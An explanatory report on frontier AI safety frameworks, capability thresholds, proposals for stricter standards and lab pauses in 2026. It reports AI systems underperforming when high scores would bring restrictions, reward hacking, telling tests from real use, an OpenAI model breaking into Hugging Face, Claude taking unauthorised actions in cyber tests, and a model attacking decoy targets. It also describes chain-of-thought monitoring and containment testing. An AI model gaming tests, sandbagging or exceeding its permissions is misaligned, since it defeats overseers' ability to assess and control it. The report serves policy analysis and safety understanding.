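# Current frontier AI safety practices and the stricter standards proposed by existential-risk researchers

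## What is a safety standard for frontier AI, and who wants a stricter one?

A safety standard for frontier AI is a rule about what a developer must do or show before it trains, uses or releases one of its most capable models. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build them, and as of early December 2026 these companies mostly follow rules they wrote themselves. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least twelve companies with a safety framework, which is a published policy on the dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. California, New York and the European Union have also passed laws, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found that the duties in such laws apply mainly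 when a company releases a system to outsiders.

Some researchers who study the risk of human extinction think current safety practices are far from adequate. They want standards closer to those for aircraft or nuclear material, and a few want the training of frontier models to stop altogether.

### From raw data to a released model

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Nobody writes the model's behaviour by hand, and new abilities sometimes appear that nobody predicted, so a developer has to test a finished model to find out what it can do.

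Pretraining is the most expensive stage. The developer runs enormous amounts of text, images and other data through the model, which gradually learns the patterns in them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a "base model", which has broad knowledge but does not yet behave like a useful assistant.

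Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the developer sets the model tasks, scores what it produces and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The scores may come from people who rate the answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Developers use this stage, among others, to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. The model can also learn to cheat at this stage, by finding a shortcut that earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted (researchers call this reward hacking). Developers alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them, then connect the model to other software. For an agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, that software includes tools such as a web browser or a command line.

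AI companies often use a model internally before any customer sees it. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 primer on internal use, starts from the expectation that companies will always use their most advanced systems this way first. Internal use differs from release in ways that matter for safety. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request and which companies keep for their own research. An internal system may also have permission to read the company's private code, change experimental code and start new training runs, none of which a public chatbot can do. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. Models thus already help to build their successors. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems would develop more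 capable successors with little or no human involvement.

A company that releases a model usually keeps the weights on its own computers and lets customers send requests, so that it can watch for misuse, filter the model's outputs and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards fairly easily.

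A standard can apply at any of these points, and the choice changes what it can prevent. A rule that applies only at release cannot prevent theft of the weights before then, or harm from a system that the company already runs internally. A rule that applies before pretraining comes early enough for both, but the developer then has to assess a model that does not exist yet. Amodei now favours rules at the earlier stages too. His 30 November 2026 outline for legislation would require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

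### Alignment, loss of control and existential risk

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. By "aims", researchers mean a pattern in what the system does, which implies nothing about consciousness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways in which training can go wrong. In the first, the developer rewards an imperfect stand-in for the real goal. In one experiment, human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human judges that the answers were right, but did not make the answers more accurate. In the second, the reward is correct but the system still learns the wrong goal. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

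Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. The same report limits the term to cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. This would happen only if a system were able to undermine human control, tended to use that ability, and had been deployed with enough access to do harm. From evidence published before December 2025, the report concluded that the systems of that time did not have the necessary abilities. It also found that experts disagree widely. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never become capable enough, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

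Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It remains hypothetical, but much of the argument about stricter standards concerns it, because a misaligned superintelligence might be able to defeat every attempt to correct it.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another loss from which humanity could never recover, such as permanently losing control over its future. A cyberattack that cost hundreds of billions of dollars or a pandemic that killed millions would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one, because people would rebuild afterwards. Amodei makes a similar distinction between a threat to public safety and a threat to humanity. He compares today's models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which can kill many people if badly designed, but says nuclear material may become the better comparison, "perhaps relatively soon".

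### Five questions that define a standard

People often call one standard "stronger" than another without saying in which respect. It helps to take a standard apart. Any safety standard, for AI or for anything else, has to answer five questions, even if its drafters left some of the answers unwritten:

1. What triggers it? For AI this could be the amount of computation in a training run, a dangerous ability that turns up in a test, or a step such as release.
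2. Who must prove what? Either the developer has to show that the model is safe, or somebody else has to show that it is dangerous.
3. How much risk does it tolerate?
4. Who decides whether the evidence is good enough?
5. What happens when the developer does not meet it?

The licensing of a new drug in the United States illustrates all five. The standard applies first when a company wants to test the drug on people, and again when it wants to sell it. The company carries the burden of proof. It must show, first with laboratory and animal data and then with trials in patients, that the drug works and is safe enough for its purpose. Kwon and Casper point out that the company must give its trial plans and results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before and during testing, long before the drug reaches the public.

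The risk the FDA tolerates depends on a drug's benefit, so it will accept side effects from a cancer drug that it would never accept from a headache pill. If the agency decides the evidence falls short, the company cannot sell the drug, even if it disagrees. The FDA can also stop a trial midway or order a drug withdrawn after approval. This strictness makes approval slow. Amodei gives seven to eight years as the typical time for a candidate drug to get through, partly because regulators assume that candidates often fail to work and often have serious safety problems.

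In 2026, leading AI companies largely set and apply their own safety standards. Each company chooses which abilities count as dangerous, runs or commissions the tests, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and decides what to do next.

A safety standard can require evidence of danger before restricting a developer, or evidence of safety before letting it proceed. Suppose a developer tests a model for the ability to help with a biological weapon and finds nothing. The first standard lets the developer proceed, while the second also requires it to show that its tests would have found the ability if the model had it. The difference is manageable for drugs, because a molecule does not react to being in a trial. But some AI models can tell a test from ordinary use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual after researchers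 told them that a high score would lead to restrictions.

Answers to the third question take several forms, which are hard to compare. A regulator can set a maximum probability of a given harm per year. A company can instead look at "marginal risk", meaning how much a new model adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose. Small increases can add up to a large one over many releases, even if each sounds reasonable on its own. A rule can also use a word like "acceptable" and leave its meaning to whoever makes the decision.

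### The four stricter standards and their proponents

Researchers who find current practice too weak have put forward four main alternatives.

- A halt would forbid all developers, normally by international agreement, to train models above a set size; its main proponent is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that published a draft treaty in November 2025.
- Proof of safety would require a mathematical guarantee, relative to an explicit model of the world, that a system will stay within stated bounds; David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark are among the researchers who set out this programme in 2024 under the name "guaranteed safe AI".
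- A numerical risk limit would set a maximum probability of catastrophe over a given period and oblige the developer to show that its model stays below it; Russell has argued for this, and the French nonprofit SaferAI works on how to estimate such probabilities.
- A safety case required in advance would make the developer present a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use before it may go ahead; Akash Wasil, Joshua Clymer and David Krueger have argued for this approach, which they call "affirmative safety".

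A broader public campaign makes a demand close to the first of these. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full wording. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. Common Dreams reported that US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill for a permanent ban.

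The four proposals share some supporters. Bengio and Russell, for instance, put their names to both the superintelligence statement and the work on guaranteed safe AI. But the researchers disagree about whether any developer could meet a strict standard with current methods. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty opens by claiming that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. On that view, assessing the next training run would be of little use, because no honest assessment could favour a run that might lead to superintelligence. People who ask for safety cases generally suppose that a developer could make a good enough argument for some models, and they would let it continue once it had done so.

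They also disagree about how much to forbid. The Future of Life Institute's statement concerns superintelligence and would allow other AI tools. MIRI would also restrict research on better algorithms and require monitoring of any cluster of chips worth more than roughly half a million dollars. They differ partly because they have different precedents in mind. MIRI models its proposal on nuclear arms control, in which governments try to keep a dangerous technology from spreading at all. Safety cases are used for aircraft and industrial plants, where engineers have decades of experience making hazardous things safe enough to use.

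Many people at the labs share the underlying worry. The Future of Life Institute says researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed its statement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) names losing control of AI systems as one of the technology's serious risks and argues that companies must slow down so that safety work can keep up. He adds that this does not mean halting training. In his November proposal he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great and that it can be developed safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe development was impossible.

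## How do leading labs decide whether a model is safe enough to use and release?

The companies' safety frameworks differ in detail but follow much the same procedure, and most arguments for stricter standards are about particular steps in it.

### The common procedure

The company first chooses its risk areas. Nearly every framework covers biological and chemical weapons, and most cover cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each area the company sets one or more capability thresholds. A threshold is usually a sentence or two describing what the model would enable some person or group to do. For example, it might describe a model that could help a science graduate make a known biological weapon.

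Labs then run tests, which researchers call evaluations. A careless test can make a model look weaker than it is, because the model may refuse a question it could have answered or fail a task for lack of the right software. Evaluators therefore try to draw out the model's full abilities, a process they call elicitation. They give it tools and many attempts, let it reason at length, and often use a version that hasn't been trained to refuse. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists full elicitation among the commitments that the frameworks share. Companies do not always achieve this; Anthropic's log of changes to its policy (2026) includes an October 2024 admission that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as taking many answers and keeping the best one.

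Labs use several kinds of tests. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, Anthropic used automated question sets, red teaming in which experts tried to get dangerous help from the model, and "uplift trials", which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Uplift trials test the actual concern most directly, but they are slow and expensive.

Staff compare the results with the threshold. No test score corresponds exactly to "significantly help", so a company may be unable to tell whether the model has reached the threshold. In that case, companies usually act as though it has.

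The safeguards depend on the threat. To guard against misuse, a company can train the model to refuse harmful requests, restrict who may use it, and add classifiers, which are separate AI models that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. It can also protect the weights against theft and monitor the model's actions in case the model itself tries to cause harm.

Finally, the company writes up the evidence, and a named executive or committee decides whether the model is safe enough. The public usually sees a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards.

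### What the three main frameworks require

The oldest framework is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which dates from 2023 and reached version 3.4 in July. The other most important frameworks are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version appeared in September 2025. The table compares the three frameworks on the five questions from the previous section.

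| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | A model reaches one of four thresholds; a Risk Report is also due every three to six months | A model reaches "High" or "Critical" in one of three categories | A test result passes an "alert threshold", which gives early warning of a "critical capability level" |
| Who must prove what? | Anthropic explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks | Staff show that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | Staff write a safety case for each level the model has reached |
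| How much risk does it tolerate? | No number; Anthropic may take rivals' risks into account | No number; OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | No number; risk must be "acceptable" |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
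| What if the model falls short? | Anthropic reports the gap; it promises delay only in certain competitive situations | At High, OpenAI holds back release; at Critical, the restriction covers development too | Google DeepMind holds back release until the safety case is adequate |

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access and independence to commit sabotage, for example by corrupting the training of their successors. The fourth, for automated research, is the closest to a formula. Anthropic's models cross it if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Suppose developers normally gain a factor of three each year from more computation and another factor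 of three from better algorithms, for a combined factor of nine. Doubling the rate would mean making two years of progress in one, a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

Anthropic needed several attempts to define even this threshold. Version 3.4 addresses a case that had come up in discussion, in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so the overall pace of progress stays level. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might simply continue. It concedes that the idea behind the threshold, the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, has been difficult to define.

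For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and separately what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic does not promise to take the industry-wide measures alone. It says that if only careful developers held back, the least careful would set the pace. The two lists can differ widely. At the automated research threshold, the industry list requires a strong argument that no user, including a team backed by a powerful state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic itself promises security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, systematic alignment assessments and better red teaming. These are useful, but a company could do all of them and still be unable to make that argument.

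Anthropic's own policy contains a stricter standard than the one the company has committed to, so the claim that current standards are insufficient is less radical than it may sound. Anthropic also thinks that outside bodies, rather than developers, should ideally decide which safety arguments are adequate.

The main addition in version 3 is the Risk Report, which covers all the models Anthropic has released and some that it uses only internally, whereas a system card describes one model. The report must assess the overall risk and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify it. If the decision depends heavily on a comparison with rivals' models, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Outside review is required only if the Trust asks for it, or if a model has crossed the automated research threshold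 and the public version of the report omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund described this as Anthropic "grading its own homework", but they still considered the reports a real improvement because no other frontier company explained in a structured way why it had decided to proceed.

OpenAI's framework is simpler in outline. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model is High in a category if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, approves of the general direction of the misuse safeguards but finds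 it very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

The published Preparedness Framework is also out of date. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version yet. It also has a second document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models above the computation thresholds in the law. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach.

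Google DeepMind's critical capability levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, with a more tentative approach to models that might undermine human control. The framework's distinctive feature is an alert threshold set low enough that a model should cross it before reaching the dangerous level, which leaves time to prepare. When a model reaches that level, an internal body must find the safety case adequate before general release. This requirement is closer in form to what Wasil, Clymer and Krueger want than anything in the other two frameworks, although Google still judges its own safety case.

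Other developers vary more. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta considers whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, and the framework provides for stopping development if Meta could not prevent one. xAI's August 2025 framework sets numerical limits. For instance, xAI's models should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about weapons. This is easy to check, but it doesn't measure the probability of catastrophe. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines" in July 2025. At the time, large commercial developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba had no comparable documents.

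### Claude and the two weapons thresholds

Anthropic calls its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers new weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. To reach it, a model must be able to replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a team with millions of dollars would otherwise have to recruit.

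In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It had concluded the same about its other leading models since June, and their system cards roughly show how firm that conclusion is.

CB-1 is a case of acting as though the model had crossed the line. In explaining the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests available. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. This delay matters because new models appear so often. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight from four companies between 9 and 18 November.

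Anthropic has become less and less comfortable with its CB-2 judgments. In June, it wrote that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, but that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This is compatible with being below the threshold, because CB-2 requires a model to replace a rare expert, and a model can be very useful to a weapons programme without doing that. Anthropic also placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, "with some uncertainty".

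Tests probably cannot settle the matter. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic used both automated tests and tests with human participants. The newest automated test the group knew of, from May, was a task in designing RNA sequences. That skill is relevant to replacing a specialist, but a weapon also needs validation, formulation and a means of spreading it, so someone has to judge how well one skill predicts ability in the whole process. Anthropic had also revised the wording of CB-2 on 26 May, shortly before the close decision on Mythos 5, to better match the threat it had in mind. The same company therefore wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided a borderline case within a few weeks, though nothing suggests that the new wording changed the result.

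Anthropic treats these models as past CB-1, so it applies the protections it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These include classifiers, controls on who may bypass them, payments to outsiders who find ways around them, and security for the weights. Anthropic also releases its most capable models in two versions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only approved organisations can use Mythos. R&D World, a trade publication, reports that when Fable's safeguards flag a request about life-science research, the system passes it to the older Opus 5.

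If Anthropic found that a model had reached CB-2, less would change than one might expect. It plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of request and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. It thinks the threshold probably calls for much stronger security, enough to resist theft by well-resourced attackers, but it lists that as a measure for the industry rather than as part of its own plan. This could be seen as a weakness or as an aid to honesty. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's view that the earlier policy attached very burdensome measures to the higher thresholds, which gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached them.

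Anthropic released its latest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports that the company said Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards were as robust as before and serious risks from misalignment remained low. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the safeguards are what allow it to offer Fable to all users. This implies that Anthropic still considers the model too dangerous for general release without them.

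### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and build zero-day exploits of every severity, without human help, in many well-defended, important real-world systems. Zero-day exploits are working attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. A model is also Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish.

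OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reports that, after several days of internal tests and with expert assessments, the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical. OpenAI immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, isolated its test environments, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened protection of the weights. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. Other AI systems read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts) and alert a security team when something looks risky.

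On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it now believed the model met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Earlier it had said only that it could not rule this out, but it had taken precautions without waiting for firmer evidence. On this point OpenAI acted much as advocates of a stricter burden of proof would want.

OpenAI began to release Astra two days after the designation, in a version that, according to the launch post, refuses advanced cyber requests. Under these frameworks, a "Critical" rating sets the level of protection a company must have in place, though people outside the field often read it as a limit on what the company may build. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for attack as well as defence. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that a small group of vetted customers received it first,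 and that OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved members of a programme for authorised security work. According to the same report, OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

Whether the safeguards are good enough for a model of this kind is a separate judgement that depends partly on how the model behaves when nothing stops it. R&D World reports an OpenAI test in which the safeguards monitored the models but did not block them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to attack decoy targets in 56% of its runs, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging but limited, because OpenAI ran the test itself, in a simulation, and some models can tell when they are being tested.

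### What the labs measure and what they judge

Labs mostly use numbers to score individual tests, such as the share of questions a model answers, the number of flaws it finds, or how much faster people work with its help. Experts then have to decide whether those results amount to "significant help" or a "functional substitute", whether the safeguards would withstand a determined attacker, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. None of the three frameworks sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. Anthropic says on its website that its Risk Reports "quantify risk", but its policy sets no numerical limit on that risk.

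Anthropic's testing rules used to be more numerical. Its first policy called for a margin between the models it tested and the threshold, equal to a sixfold increase in effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms). In 2024 it replaced this with informal estimates, saying that the science of evaluation could not support a precise margin and that fixed tests can miss new risks or indicate danger too early. These objections are fair, but the change leaves outsiders with little to check beyond the quality of the company's reasoning. In early 2026 Anthropic itself wrote that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

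Some of these judgements also build on earlier ones. In July, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as "very low", arguing that Fable 5 had already received that rating and that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying tendencies. This is a sensible way to save effort between similar models, but an error in the assessment of Fable 5 would carry over into that of Opus 5.

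### Training and internal use

The frameworks began mainly as rules for release, but they now also cover some earlier stages, including internal use. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover an internal model if it does large-scale research without supervision, or if it poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. But Anthropic is mainly required to disclose these risks. It has thirty days to publish an analysis after determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, and the next Risk Report reviews whether the decision to use the model was reasonable. The model may have been in use for weeks by then. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework extends its safety-case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its capability levels for AI research.

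OpenAI's practice has changed most since the summer. The company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the Hugging Face incident and the early findings on Astra had made safeguards throughout training more urgent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes the arrangement that followed. A model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use, and another to move from internal use to external release. During research, the model has no live internet access, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models look for ways out of the containment. Once employees start using the model for practical work, OpenAI monitors every internal deployment that involves tools. The company has also introduced safety cases.

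The first review in that sequence still comes after the company has begun training the model, so nobody has to argue beforehand that the training run itself is safe. The Safety Advisory Group's role is also looser than the Preparedness Framework might suggest, since OpenAI writes that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the group.

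## What have labs promised about stopping, and when have they stopped?

Several leading labs have promised to stop training, using or selling a model if they cannot make it safe enough. Those promises have become more conditional since 2023, but OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their work in the second half of 2026. A pause here means a temporary stop by one company.

### The promises of 2023 to 2025

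In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to adopt stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability, and to pause if it could not get them ready in time. As late as May 2025, it publicly committed "not to train or deploy" models that could do catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Including training made this more demanding than a promise about release alone, which would still let a company train such a model and keep it on its own computers.

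Anthropic's promise had an exception from the start, well before the 2026 rewrite, though many readers seem to have missed it. Williams and Freund trace how the exception's wording changed. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. The second version, from October 2024, was much more permissive. It let Anthropic relax its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also invest heavily in persuading the US government to act.

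According to its February 2026 account of the original plan, Anthropic also wanted rivals to copy the policy and expected its thresholds to serve as public warnings. When a model crossed one, Anthropic would add the required safeguards itself and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to require the same. Even in 2023, it suspected that no single company could meet the requirements at the highest thresholds, such as protecting a model against misuse by states, so keeping those promises depended on help from others. It hoped governments would be involved by the time models reached those thresholds.

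The labs came closest to a common promise in May 2024, when sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. The clause makes no exception for competition. But the commitments are voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has stayed under them.

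The companies restored the exception for rivals' actions in their own frameworks. OpenAI may relax its requirements because of a rival's dangerous release, but it undertakes to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's February 2025 framework covers models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so it stops covering a model once a competitor offers one that can do the same thing.

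### When Anthropic would pause now

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, dropped the general promise. In version 3.4, Anthropic commits to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

- Anthropic has such a model, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it will delay development and deployment until it has one, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
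- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and it will delay until it can.

Third, if a competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

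Neither situation includes the weapons thresholds. If Anthropic concluded that a model could replace a world-leading bioweapons specialist, this part of the policy would not require it to wait. Williams and Freund say the bar for a "highly capable" model is very high.

The two situations leave out the one that worries people most, a close race against a careless rival. The first situation requires Anthropic to have a clear lead, which it wouldn't have in a close race. A single careless rival is enough to rule out the second, which requires all relevant competitors to have strong protections. Such a race is a realistic possibility, since Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether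 either situation applies.

Even when the first commitment applies, it can expire, because delaying uses up the lead that triggered it. If Anthropic were four months ahead, the obligation would lapse after at most four months of delay, and probably sooner. That might be enough time to fix a known security flaw, but probably not to solve an open problem in alignment.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if its rivals were lax. It now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if its rivals are careful or far behind. The two arrangements could lead to the same result if every lab knew what the others were doing. But the industry is secretive and labs usually don't know, in which case Anthropic now carries on by default where it would previously have been cautious.

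Anthropic clarified in its April note on version 3.1 that it can still pause whenever it likes. In the current policy, it also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the two commitments do not cover.

### Why Anthropic gave up the general promise

Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, so crossing one did not produce the public alarm it had hoped for. Governments had moved slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness. Some of the safeguards it had planned for later models might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that security that could stop the most capable states from stealing a model's weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined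 the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them, but thought that would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change and led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post from the same day. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding [itself] to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

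Some people understandably felt misled. A promise that a company can rewrite at any time is a weak one, and Anthropic rewrote this one before it had to do the hardest part. The timing makes the complaint stronger. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an automated research threshold called AI R&D-4, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing it would have required the company to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Two weeks later, version 3 replaced that threshold with a higher one and turned the corresponding argument into a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and its new Risk Reports cover some of the same ground.

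Williams and Freund nevertheless came to support the change. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, and fallen behind as a result. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it an incentive to argue that each model added little to the risk. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its reasoning. They prefer the third, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

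I think they are right about honesty, but the change still had a downside, which they acknowledge. A pause would have been a hard-to-ignore sign to the public that a leading company thought the danger was serious. A Risk Report in which the company called the risk unacceptable and then justified going ahead would attract much less attention. They also worried that other companies would take the revision as permission to weaken their own commitments.

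### What stopped in 2026

Within months of the rewrite, the companies began to pause.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What stopped | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work on GPT-6 Astra that fell short of stricter security rules | Until the work met the rules | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | To strengthen safeguards after its agents broke into Hugging Face |
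| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
| Disclosed 31 August | Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks | Claude had taken unauthorised actions during cyber tests |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access |
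| 28 September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | Researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve security and alignment |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Use of a new frontier model to improve its successors | 14 days after training, as a trial | To give people time to study the model |

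Much work continued during these pauses. In August, OpenAI continued Astra work that met its new rules, and it began releasing the model on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run. It also kept selling its existing products.

Anthropic's summer pause covered only some of its training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and gave its pretraining researchers work on safeguards. Product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. Fortune (2026) dates the first of these moves to April, before Anthropic disclosed the incidents in July. Axios wrote of both companies at the time that "neither is stopping".

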